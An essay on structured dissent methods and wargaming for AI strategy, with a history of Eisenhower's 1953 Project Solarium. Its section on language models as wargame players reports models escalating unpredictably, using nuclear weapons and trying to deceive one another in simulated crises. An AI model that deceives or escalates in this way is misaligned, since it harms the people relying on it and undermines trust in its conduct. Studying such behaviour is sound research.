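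In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the plan and its assumptions, and the planners defend, repair or abandon it, but nobody writes a counter-plan. The management researcher Richard Cosier identified this as the fundamental difference from dialectical inquiry. Criticism alone is certainly less work, and Cosier suggested that it might bring the same benefits. A devil's advocate examining a plan to race to AGI could attack the assumption that the United States will keep its lead, and stop there. Under dialectical inquiry, somebody would have to assume that China will catch up whatever Washington does and write a policy for that world, perhaps a treaty signed while the lead still gives the United States bargaining power. The managers can then compare the weaknesses of both plans, instead of rejecting the first and adopting an alternative that nobody has examined.

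Competing-team exercises resemble dialectical inquiry in this respect, but their teams don't have to start from opposite assumptions. All the teams may therefore share a belief, such as that frontier AI will always need enormous data centres. Mason's second step could expose that belief by making somebody plan for the opposite.

### Conflict against consensus

In an early test, Cosier and two colleagues (1978) had 108 business undergraduates manage an imaginary shop with two products. The students set the price, product mix, advertising and sales promotion over eight rounds. After the second round, some received a plan and a counter-plan, some a plan and a critique, some one expert's plan, and some nothing. In all three simulated markets, the students given the critique made more profit than those given the counter-plan or the expert's plan.

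Supporters of dialectical inquiry objected that the students hadn't debated. They had only read two documents, so the experiment tested Mason's written materials more than his method. Cosier and Charles Schwenk, another management researcher, later suggested that results of this kind occur because people given a critique may work out their own assumptions from the data, while people given a plan and a counter-plan may be tempted to pick one of the two. Similarly, a president who hears three polished briefings could conclude that there are only three options.

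David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) gave groups of MBA students a business case and assigned each group to dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. In this line of experiments, the dialectical groups split in two. One half wrote a plan with its assumptions, and the other wrote a counter-plan that negated those assumptions. Judges who taught or researched management then rated each group's recommendations and assumptions. The dialectical and devil's advocacy groups both did better than the consensus groups, and the dialectical groups brought out better assumptions than the devil's advocacy groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

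In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning. Again, the conflict groups made better decisions but accepted them less, though this time there was no difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. With practice, the managers made better decisions, took less time and reacted better to the process, which is encouraging for governments that plan to hold more than one exercise.

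*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with what its members could do individually. The conflict groups produced better recommendations and assumptions than their best member, while the consensus groups did not beat even their average member. Argument apparently did more than let the cleverest person win, but this rests on the opinion of judges, who could not know how the plans would have turned out.

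Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, tried to avoid this dependence on judges by using a computerised business game. Sixteen groups of four students played over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played for a day. The dialectical groups spent more on factories and on research and development than the devil's advocacy, consensus and control groups, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of better long-term planning. Profits would have been a more convincing measure, since a company can easily invest too much, and there were only two groups of managers per method. The players were more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, and found the dialectical debates exhilarating. The lower satisfaction reported earlier may therefore depend on the task. People may enjoy arguing about a game they will continue next week more than arguing about a case on paper.

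Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found neither dialectical inquiry nor devil's advocacy better than the other. Some later comparisons favoured devil's advocacy, the simpler method. In Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, the devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose better ones. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task with no clear structure. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer.

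Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies that followed Mason's and concluded that the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. The experiments mostly used students and the field studies mostly used practising managers, so the difference might reflect the participants as much as the method. It might also reflect a lower standard of proof in the field studies, which generally had no comparison group and were often written by the method's advocates.

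For an AI strategy contest, the choice between the two methods probably matters less than the loss of commitment. Suppose a president hears a treaty team and a racing team and chooses the treaty. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies then have to help verify a treaty that their officials may have spent six weeks arguing against. A worse plan that everyone accepts could do better than a good plan that half the government resents. Conflict also doesn't always improve the decision. In a mid-1990s experiment in which groups worked by computer messages sent at different times, the dialectical groups took longer than the consensus groups and felt they had examined the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no better.

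### Sincere and assigned opponents

Organisers also have to decide whether the teams should believe what they argue. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has tested this by keeping the arguments identical and changing only the dissenter's reason for making them. She describes the first experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In Nemeth's experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that each participant favoured a low sum. Each thought the messages on the screen came from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. In one version, all the others agreed with the participant. In another, one of them seemed to sincerely want a high award. In a third, that person made the same arguments because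 the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make the devil's advocate as realistic as possible. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed from a script. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position, some knew that the advocate believed the opposite, and some did not know what the advocate believed. None of the three versions led participants to suggest significantly more or better solutions. Sincere dissent did, even though the sincere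 dissenter and the believing devil's advocate held the same opinion and typed the same words. Nemeth suspects that people respond differently to someone playing a part, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

Other research is more favourable to the devil's advocate. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that an assigned devil's advocate did reduce a group's tendency to look for information supporting its preferred choice, though less than real disagreement did. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested both devil's advocacy and real disagreement on 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, so this line of research is not based only on students.

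Sincere disagreement can help a group even when every member starts out wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members began with different favourites found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody had initially favoured that candidate.

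Nemeth also doubts red teams, because their members play a role too. Her objection is only partly convincing. Her scripts kept every argument the same, so the experiments could measure how listeners react to an argument but not whether an opponent finds a new one. An engineer on a red team who works out how to hide a data centre from inspectors has found something useful, even with no wish to cheat. Sincerity matters more for claims that nobody can check, such as how far Beijing can be trusted.

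The benefit of sincere dissent is a reason to have people who really want a halt argue for one, whereas Project Solarium assigned its teams their strategies. But sincere advocates may also protect the weak points of their own plans from criticism. Chanin and Simko propose that two teams develop plans and then exchange them, each arguing for the other's. Nemeth's results suggest that an exchange at the start would lose much of the benefit of sincere dissent. An organiser could have sincere advocates argue for their own plans first and swap afterwards, though none of these experiments tried that order.

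### Premortems and competing hypotheses

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. It needs no opposing team, and it gives loyal colleagues permission to criticise because finding faults is the task.

In a series of experiments, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people explained an event at greater length, and with more concrete incidents, when they regarded it as certain. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. Supporters often claim, based on these experiments, that imagining an event as past makes people about 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it, but the researchers did not measure whether the reasons were correct.

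Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than the other forms of criticism they tried, including listing its advantages and drawbacks. Lower confidence is an improvement if the participants had been overconfident, but nobody carried out the plan, so there was no way to know whether they had been. Advocates of a verified slowdown who imagined their treaty collapsing in 2031 would probably also become less confident, but they would still need a way to tell the likely causes of collapse from the merely vivid ones.

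The analysis of competing hypotheses looks more rigorous. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop intelligence analysts from collecting evidence for a favourite theory. Analysts write the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, mark whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Suppose satellites detect a large new power station in western China. The station fits both a secret AI project and an aluminium smelter, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

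Analysis of competing hypotheses has had disappointing results in tests on people. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the technique reduced bias towards a favoured explanation only among participants with no background in intelligence analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested 50 British intelligence analysts, some trained in the technique and others using their usual methods. The analysts judged how likely a person was to belong to each of four imaginary tribes, and the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The trained analysts were no more accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Averaging several analysts' answers and correcting them statistically for inconsistency helped much more.

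Intelligence agencies taught this technique for years before anyone ran these tests. An organiser planning an AI strategy contest should be wary of any procedure whose main evidence is that it looks systematic.

### Wargames as experiments

None of these methods includes an opponent who reacts. Wargames do, but most organisers run a game only once or twice, and chance can easily decide a single game.

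Suppose rivals sabotage an AI project in 40 per cent of games with inspectors and 60 per cent of games without them. An experiment would need roughly 95 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With two teams of five people in each game, that makes 1,900 players. A government could recruit that many volunteers, but there are too few former national security advisers to fill those places.

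Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, who have worked together on nuclear wargaming at Berkeley, used an online game in *Evidence of the unthinkable* (2023) to examine whether the kinds of nuclear weapon in a country's arsenal affect the decision to use them. Three players, each running a country, negotiate, trade and fight on a shared map, and the researchers change the available weapons between games. They also put the question to survey respondents, who consider a fixed situation alone instead of dealing with two other people who may bluff or retaliate. Online play lets many people take part, but most have no experience of government.

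Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer recruited more experienced players for the International Crisis War Game, later run at the Hoover Institution. Their 2023 article, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, draws on 580 players. Some teams learned that they could break into the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Confidence in their own cyberattack was more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability, because it encouraged teams to campaign aggressively against the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear of a vulnerability did not push teams into striking first with nuclear weapons, but vulnerable teams were more inclined to hand launch decisions to subordinates or machines.

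Repeated play can provide this kind of result, but a briefing can't. Theorists had plausible arguments for both panic and restraint, and the games gave some reason to worry about overconfidence instead. This bears on deterrence by sabotage, because a state that is sure its sabotage will work might attempt more of it than the strategy's supporters expect. That is an analogy, though, since the games were about nuclear command and did not measure behaviour around data centres.

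### Language models as players

AI players could complete thousands of games overnight. Researchers have been testing language models in this role since about 2023. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the specific results are already out of date, but the sources of distortion may persist.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from peaceful talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Because no people played, the results don't show whether the models were more warlike than people.

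Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts, who played in teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose. The results also depended on the model, and on whether it decided for the whole team at once or first wrote out a discussion among the players. These discussions were shallow and unnaturally harmonious. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the models' choices.

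Lamparth's last finding would matter a great deal to an organiser, because a main reason for using AI players is to replay a game with a reckless Chinese leader in place of a cautious one. If the model behaves the same way under both descriptions, the replay can't show how the change of leader affects the outcome.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model gave in to its opponent's demands, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

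In another exercise, an AI player never even threatened a nuclear strike. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. The two sides played through about the next 24 hours in five turns.

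When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and staged media footage to make the boarding look like aggression. Some of NATO's players wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. The AI also invented a legal basis for the Russian presence, and the players had to debate how to answer it. These moves recall Schelling's case for games, since they gave the players specific problems they might not have listed beforehand.

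The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found much of this realistic, but several thought the AI too rational. It escalated step by step, while real Russian leaders have swung between restraint and sharp, disproportionate action. Wolfe attributes the AI's caution partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and gave Vladimir Putin's regime the greatest weight without describing how Putin makes decisions. Some players also complained that the pressure kept rising whatever NATO did. The prompt was supposed to let the AI adapt, for instance by giving the defence ministry slightly more weight after a NATO attack, but these adjustments were too small to change its behaviour.

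Wolfe recommends a detailed profile of the leader, including personal triggers and tolerance for risk. Lamparth's results with pacifist and sociopath profiles suggest that a profile may not change how the AI plays, so an organiser should first check that different profiles lead to different play. Wolfe also judges that the AI did well at creating the dilemmas a human red team would, but this is hard to establish from one game with no human red team for comparison.

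Much of the contrast between Payne's games and Wolfe's probably comes from their different models, scenarios and rules. Payne's models faced each other in a nuclear crisis, while Wolfe's dealt with a drilling platform and had an explicit penalty for escalation. Neither result is a forecast of what a government would do. An organiser who wants a peaceful or violent outcome might be able to get it by changing a few lines of the prompt, and a sponsor who reads only the summary would not know.

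Repeating games with the same model does not remove these distortions. Suppose, for illustration, that differences between models account for a tenth of the variance (a measure of spread) in results, and chance differences between games account for the rest. If a single game has a variance of 1, the average of n games with one model has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9/n. Playing more games shrinks only the 0.9/n term.

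| What the organiser runs | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of games, each with a different model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 games with one model | 0.19 | about 5 |
| 1,000 games with one model | 0.1009 | about 10 |
| 100 games with each of ten models | 0.0109 | about 92 |

A thousand games with one model are therefore about as informative as ten games with ten different models. Using more models helps, but real models learn from much of the same text and share some of their errors, so the last row is optimistic. Even a perfect average would describe how language models play, not how the Chinese leadership would behave.

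AI players are better suited to finding strategies than to measuring how often people would use them. An organiser could run a draft treaty through a thousand games, collect the ways the models evade it, and ask human inspectors which would work, since whether a loophole is real does not depend on who finds it. Human players could then play the few versions of the game that looked most informative. To estimate how often something would happen, such as states resorting to sabotage, the organiser would first have to show that the models match people in games that people have also played, and repeat the check for each new model.

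### Applying the results to AI strategy

Most of the people in the group experiments were students, but the results with managers suggest this is not the most serious problem. A larger one, which Fjermestad points out, is that leaders played a clear part in the case and field studies but were missing from the experiments. Schweiger's groups made their own decisions, whereas the teams in a competing-team exercise present their arguments to someone else, who decides. That person may already favour one side, have little time or be campaigning for re-election, so better arguments within the teams do not guarantee a better choice.

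The cases were also short and self-contained. Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged that their participants received all their information from one source, while real strategic decision-makers have to work out what information they need and where to find it. Much of the dispute over AI is at that earlier stage. A team comparing a halt with a race isn't told how difficult alignment is, how many hidden chips China has or when AGI will arrive. Real strategy teams also keep working together after the decision, so they carry any resentments into their later work.

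Researchers could score the hiring groups on whether they found the best candidate, the shop on its profits, and the intelligence analysts against calculated probabilities. Judges rated the business plans without knowing the outcome, but they could compare them with decades of other companies. There are no earlier transitions to superintelligence to use for comparison, so a judge who prefers one AI strategy to another relies on the same disputed assumptions as the teams. Umpires have the same problem in games such as Intelligence Rising, in which people play governments and AI companies.

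A researcher could get around part of the problem by using a document with known flaws. The researcher would give 60 groups of officials the same draft treaty, in which engineers and lawyers had planted five flaws, such as an inspection clause that covers computers a state owns but not those it rents abroad. The researcher would randomly assign the groups to consensus, devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or a premortem, then count how many planted flaws each group found and how many sound clauses it wrongly judged to be flawed. The officials would be the right kind of people working on the right kind of document, and the counts would not depend on anyone's view of when AGI will arrive. The experiment would still favour procedures that catch the sort of flaw an expert can think of planting.

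## Project Solarium, 1953: three teams, three strategies, one president

In the summer of 1953, three teams spent about six weeks working out rival American strategies towards the Soviet Union, then argued for them before President Dwight Eisenhower in a single day. Unlike the group experiments, Project Solarium had a leader who heard the teams and then had to decide. People who recommend a contest between whole strategies usually have Solarium in mind.

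Project Solarium became famous only long after it ended. Hudson (2023) recounts in *Solarium at 70* that most of the papers stayed secret for more than 30 years and that Eisenhower's memoirs do not mention the exercise. Many of the papers are now published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's collection of historical documents. They show that the contest was well run, that the teams refused to agree at the end, and that the final policy owed a good deal to people outside the teams.

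### From the sunroom to the War College

Eisenhower inherited containment, the policy of holding Soviet power within its existing limits until it weakened. In the 1952 campaign, the Republicans had attacked it as defeatist and talked of liberating Eastern Europe. Most of that talk came from John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state. Eisenhower thought Truman had made containment too military and too expensive. The new Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, wanted much lower defence spending, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large build-up.

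On 8 May 1953 Dulles made his case to Eisenhower in the White House solarium. The best-known reconstruction of their talk is in *Waging Peace* (1998), by the historian Richard Immerman and Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department under Eisenhower. By their account, Dulles believed that time was working against the United States. He wanted to warn Moscow that crossing a fixed line could bring general war, and to push back the gains communists had already made. Eisenhower disagreed about time and thought some form of containment could still work, but he ordered a study of the alternatives rather than overrule Dulles. In the slightly different account of Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, Dulles sketched the three alternatives and two other officials proposed the teams.

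Early on, the organisers quietly dropped a fourth alternative, preventive war, which might have involved a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union. The historian Melvyn Leffler has noted that no team examined détente, a relaxation of tension through negotiation. The choice of strategies therefore settled a good deal before the teams met. In an AI exercise, an organiser who assigned teams to racing, a verified slowdown and defensive acceleration would likewise have rejected a halt without hearing the case for it.

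The personnel list with Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) names a chairman, members and alternates for each team, with a note on what each person knew. Eisenhower had approved the list by 22 May, on the understanding that some people might be unable to serve. Several were replaced, and of the three recommended chairmen, only the diplomat George Kennan, who had devised containment, led a team. A panel under General James Doolittle wrote the teams' terms of reference.

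| Team | Leader | Assigned policy | View of time | The team's estimate of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force A | George Kennan | Contain the Soviet Union without materially raising the risk of general war | On America's side, if the West stays strong | About $40 billion a year, perhaps more |
| Task Force B | Major General James McCormack | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if its forces cross | Useful, if a firm warning keeps the peace | No lower than current spending, but no more small wars to pay for |
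| Task Force C | Admiral Richard Conolly | Disrupt the Soviet bloc and roll back its power | Against America, until somebody reverses the trend | About $60 billion a year at first, under $45 billion by 1958 |

The instructions for Kennan's team included the working assumption that time was on America's side. Conolly's team studied the Soviet threat and concluded the opposite. Dulles and Eisenhower had disagreed about this in the sunroom, so the exercise repeated their central disagreement without giving anyone a way to resolve it.

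The teams worked in the basement of the National War College in Washington under a cover story. They shared a small technical staff, including one officer who advised all three on costs. The plan called for the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the State Department and others to brief the teams together, and for outside experts to help in the belief that they were working on a college project. Each team would present a draft to Doolittle's panel, revise it, and present it again before seeing the president. The plan also had the teams meet often to hear about each other's work. These meetings may have weakened their incentive to gather evidence, but they also gave each team several weeks to find answers to the others' objections.

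The three teams had equal access to intelligence, but Michael Gallagher, who studied this side of the exercise and later co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission as a congressman, found that the intelligence was incomplete and inconclusive. The CIA's director admitted this at the time. The specialists on each team filled the gaps with their own speculation.

### The three cases and their weak points

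The National Security Council's staff summarised each team's case with help from that team's members, and Lay's *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (1953) circulated the summaries.

Kennan's team thought the risk of general war was fairly low, but it still wanted American forces to match Soviet capabilities, whatever Moscow's intentions seemed to be. The team judged that the economy could sustain this for ten years or more, and that taxes should stay where they were or rise. The United States would also expand trade, strengthen its allies, and negotiate when it could. The plan was more ambitious than "continued containment" suggests, because the team wanted to reduce Soviet control over Eastern Europe and China by steps short of war, then wait for Soviet society to change.

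The team's strategy was weakest on Germany. The team proposed to offer Moscow a reunified, independent Germany, with foreign troops either withdrawn or confined to enclaves that could be supplied by sea. At the same time, it would rearm West Germany outside both NATO and the joint West European army then under discussion. Its members conceded that this would strain NATO but did not think it would destroy the alliance. Their strategy depended on allies more than either of the others did, but it began with a proposal likely to frighten France.

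McCormack's team, which was unrelated to the Team B that challenged the CIA in 1976, drew its line along the existing borders of the Soviet bloc, including parts of the Middle East and South Asia that no American commitment covered. If bloc forces crossed it, the United States would use its full power to defeat the Soviet Union. It would announce this in advance, ideally through a joint resolution of Congress. The team expected this warning to prevent wars like the one in Korea. The team described its plan as a frame around existing policy and accepted many of the other teams' recommendations, so its alternative was less complete than theirs.

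The historian H. W. Brands complained that this team never said clearly where the line was. The summary places it at the bloc's borders but is vaguer about what would count as crossing it. A "trifling border incident" would not, and if local communists seized power from inside, the United States would keep its freedom of action. A Soviet planner might conclude that small steps and takeovers by local parties were fairly safe. The threat would also become less believable over time. Conolly's team estimated that within five years the Soviet Union could deal the United States a destructive blow. After that, a president who carried out the threat over a strip of Iran would be risking New York.

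Conolly's team set specific tasks for the first five years and looser guidelines for the next seven, and left the overthrow of communist rule in China for later. Early on, Chinese Nationalist troops would capture the island of Hainan, and the United States would greatly expand its covert operations. If the fighting in Korea resumed, the United States would use atomic weapons there. Spending would rise steeply at first, but the team promised savings once America had won the cold war.

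The plan would work only if Moscow gave up one position after another without choosing to fight, and the team admitted that it carried a greater risk of general war. The team wanted the public to understand the policy fully and to accept higher spending and universal military training, but it also wanted to hide much of the plan, even from allies, whom it expected to object. When Eisenhower suggested briefing congressional leaders, Conolly replied that he would have to sanitise 90 per cent of his presentation.

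Later events settled some of the teams' claims. Kennan's team warned that France might lose the will to go on fighting in Indochina, and France gave up the war the next year. Conolly's team correctly expected severe strain between Moscow and Beijing by 1965, although the two governments fell out without the campaign that was supposed to divide them. Nobody tried rollback in Eastern Europe on the scale Conolly's team proposed. The closest test came in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising and the United States stayed out for fear of a major war. That supports the objection that Moscow would fight to keep its satellites, but it can't show how the full plan would have gone.

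### The president's day

According to Cutler's *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President*, Eisenhower wanted the presentation to start at 8.30 in the morning, with two hours for each team. He wanted as much time as possible for questions, but all of them would wait until the end so that they didn't cut into the next team's time. The State Department's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) list 60 people at the event on 16 July, including the vice-president, the secretaries of state, defence and the Treasury, the military chiefs and all 21 team members.

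The published papers' editors found no full record of the discussion, so much depends on Cutler's note of Eisenhower's closing remarks. Eisenhower praised the presentations and said their similarities mattered more than their differences. He thought the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, and asked what the United States would do with Russia afterwards. He warned that a government that demanded more of a free people than they wanted to give would need more and more controls and end up with a garrison state. These remarks weigh heavily against rollback and suggest little enthusiasm for a threat of general war that the United States might have to carry out.

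Eisenhower then asked the teams to meet and combine the best features of all three plans into one policy. After he left the room, they refused. Kennan's and Conolly's teams were the furthest apart and disagreed about what the Russians wanted. Their members said they could write a watered-down compromise but would not really agree with it. Some were also tired and overdue elsewhere. Eisenhower "seemed very put out" when Cutler told him, and left Cutler to decide what to do next.

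Andrew Goodpaster, a member of Conolly's team who became Eisenhower's staff secretary, gave a more flattering account of that afternoon. In 1980 he said that Eisenhower had summed up all three reports without notes for at least half an hour, and that Kennan had spoken of the president's "intellectual ascendancy" over everyone in the room. Kennan's 1972 memoir includes nothing like this, but he did not object when Goodpaster repeated the story in front of him in 1988. The seven points in Cutler's note look more like a list of cautions than a synthesis. Cutler may have left a lot out, but if Eisenhower had already combined the plans, he had less reason to ask the teams to combine them.

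### What entered NSC 162/2

Council staff condensed the three reports, and the Council discussed the summaries on 30 July. The Planning Board, a group of officials from the main departments, then drafted a new basic security policy, which the Council debated that autumn. The Council adopted the revised version, NSC 162/2, on 29 October (National Security Council, 1953). NSC 162/2 lists the July memorandum on Project Solarium among its references, which is better documentary evidence than most exercises leave, but it does not show which ideas came from which team.

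NSC 162/2 called for a strong military posture that emphasized the ability to inflict massive retaliatory damage. In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available for use as other munitions. This policy was the core of the "New Look", Eisenhower's attempt to deter the Soviet Union at a cost the country could afford for decades.

Accounts differ on how much each team contributed to the resulting policy. Kennan wrote that Eisenhower approved his team's concept, and he enjoyed the thought that Dulles, who had dismissed him from the State Department, now had to carry it out. The journalist Charles Murphy, in the first public report on the exercise in 1956, described the result as a mixture of containment and the declared line. Glenn Snyder, a scholar of national security, wrote in 1962 that it was mostly containment and that the absence of anything from the rollback team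 marked the end of "liberation" as a policy. Campbell Craig considers the nuclear emphasis of McCormack's team the most significant contribution. Gregory Mitrovich's *Undermining the Kremlin* (2000) treats the Planning Board's draft as the final synthesis of all three reports.

William Pickett, the historian whose request led to the release of the reports in 1985, found something from every team in a "Proposed New Basic Concept" of 30 July. He traced its proposals on military strength, self-reliant allies and selective foreign aid to Kennan's team. He traced a public statement of the areas where a Soviet advance would mean general war to McCormack's team, and limited aggressive action to remove Soviet-dominated areas "within the free world" to Conolly's. But such action fell far short of freeing Poland or Hungary, and the document predated NSC 162/2 by three months. Kennan's German plan got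 little attention.

None of the three teams proposed the savings that made the New Look distinctive. Kennan's team expected to exceed the planned budget, McCormack's did not claim that its policy would bring long-term spending below current levels, and Conolly's wanted far more money immediately. The pressure to economize came from Humphrey and Joseph Dodge, the budget director, who fought the Joint Chiefs over it after the exercise ended. The Chiefs also held a separate exercise on military structure, Sequoia, which contributed to the same policy. Bowie, who sat on the Planning Board, said in 1988 that Solarium did not directly produce a strategy. The Korean armistice in late July and the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August also came between the presentations and the final paper.

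### Did it change Eisenhower's mind?

Bowie and Immerman think Eisenhower used the exercise to re-establish containment, which he already favoured in a less expensive form. Bowie recalled that the president wanted his officials to hear the arguments and then hear him say "This is the way it's going to be." Immerman went further in 1990, writing that Eisenhower "stacked the deck". His evidence was circumstantial. Eisenhower wanted Kennan for the containment team, and he put Goodpaster on the rollback team to moderate it, as Goodpaster later confirmed.

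Part of this argument fits the documents poorly. Bowie and Immerman say that Paul Nitze, chief author of Truman's expensive military strategy, was the first choice to lead the containment team and that Eisenhower was behind his rejection. But the list of 18 May, which Eisenhower approved, already has Kennan as chairman and Nitze as an ordinary member. Nitze did not serve in the end. He may have been the first choice earlier, but nothing in the list shows it.

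The order of events strengthens the argument that Eisenhower did not change his mind. On 8 May he rejected Dulles's claim that time was running out and defended a form of containment. On 16 July he listed the dangers of war and of excessive spending. In October he adopted containment with a nuclear emphasis and a concern for cost. Showing that the teams converted him would require a document from before July in which he leans towards rollback or a declared line, and the papers in *Foreign Relations* include none. His request for a merged plan could mean that he was open to parts of all three strategies, or that he wanted every faction's name on the result.

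Historians have less evidence about how the exercise affected everyone else. Goodpaster said in 1967 that its purpose was to deepen the understanding of senior advisers, some of whom had little experience, and in 1982 that it gave the administration a single controlling idea. The best test would be to compare Dulles's position on 8 May, preserved in the National Archives' *Solarium Project, Principal Points Made by Secretary of State* (1953), point by point with the records of what he argued in the Council from 30 July to October. But any shift might have come from working for Eisenhower every day rather than from one day of briefings. The fight over the defence budget lasted into the autumn, so the advisers clearly did not agree on everything.

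The sceptics mostly judge the exercise by the policy that followed. Brands argued in 1989 that the New Look ran into trouble as soon as the Soviet Union sped up its nuclear programme, and that Eisenhower then let policy drift. Craig points out that Eisenhower kept changing nuclear strategy privately for years, which leaves Solarium with little lasting effect. Ionut Popescu, in a 2017 book on grand strategy, notes that defence costs kept rising against the president's wishes. The sceptics criticise the New Look fairly, but they blame the teams for a policy that other people finished.

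A simpler reason for doubt is that Eisenhower never repeated the exercise in his remaining seven years in office. Expert panels advised him in 1955 and 1957, but Hudson finds no sign that either copied Solarium. In early 1970s interviews about their careers, two former team members each gave Solarium only a few sentences. Its reputation rose with Eisenhower's in the 1980s, when historians came to see him as an active and cunning president. Secrecy explains some of the earlier silence about Solarium, but it would not have stopped Eisenhower from ordering another exercise.

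### Features that may have mattered

Most imitators would find Eisenhower's personal involvement the hardest feature to copy. He approved the members, set the timetable and spent a whole day on the exercise with his most senior officials. He also had enough military experience to question the teams himself. His involvement also makes it harder to call the contest neutral, because he could shape the options and teams he was judging.

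The teams competed on fairly equal terms, with seven members and two hours each and the same technical staff, so none could win simply by having better charts. Each had to present a whole policy. Lay's summaries cover costs, allies and proposed actions, and the containment and rollback teams added lists of laws Congress would have to pass. That level of detail exposed contradictions, such as a rollback plan that needed public support but could not be made public. An AI team arguing for a halt would similarly have to say who inspects the data centres, what laws Congress must pass and what happens to the companies' investors.

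Solarium was unusual in mixing assigned advocates with sincere ones. Kennan believed in containment before he was assigned it, and he later said his team could openly disagree with its instructions. Goodpaster's role on the rollback team was closer to restraining it. By July the teams disagreed so strongly that they would not write a joint paper. Either the organisers had chosen people who already believed in their strategies, or six weeks of advocacy had persuaded some of them. If advocacy persuaded them, an AI contest could leave officials more divided than before.

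Sharing the same facts helped the teams with only some questions. All three agreed that the American economy could support a large defence programme for years, a question on which they had figures and a shared costing adviser. They disagreed about Soviet intentions, on which the intelligence was poor. Teams testing AI strategies would likewise probably agree on the number of chips in known data centres but disagree about whether Beijing would keep a treaty.

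Solarium also had no one playing the Soviet Union. McCormack's team predicted that the Soviets would "most probably adopt a defensive posture" in response to the team's policy, but no opponent was there to respond differently. This was a serious omission because the strategies depended so heavily on the other side's reaction. We can't tell from a single exercise which features helped, and the experiments on dialectical inquiry are a better guide to that.

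### Imitations, and the missing contest on AI

Calls for a new Solarium multiplied after 2008, when Michèle Flournoy and Shawn Brimley, two defence policy specialists, proposed building its methods into regular national planning. In 2022 another group of analysts suggested an exercise on China in which one team would argue for defeating it, another for separating the US and Chinese economies, and a third for managed competition. The US Army has used the name for conferences of sergeants. As of 2023, Hudson knew of no presidential administration that had attempted another Solarium exercise.

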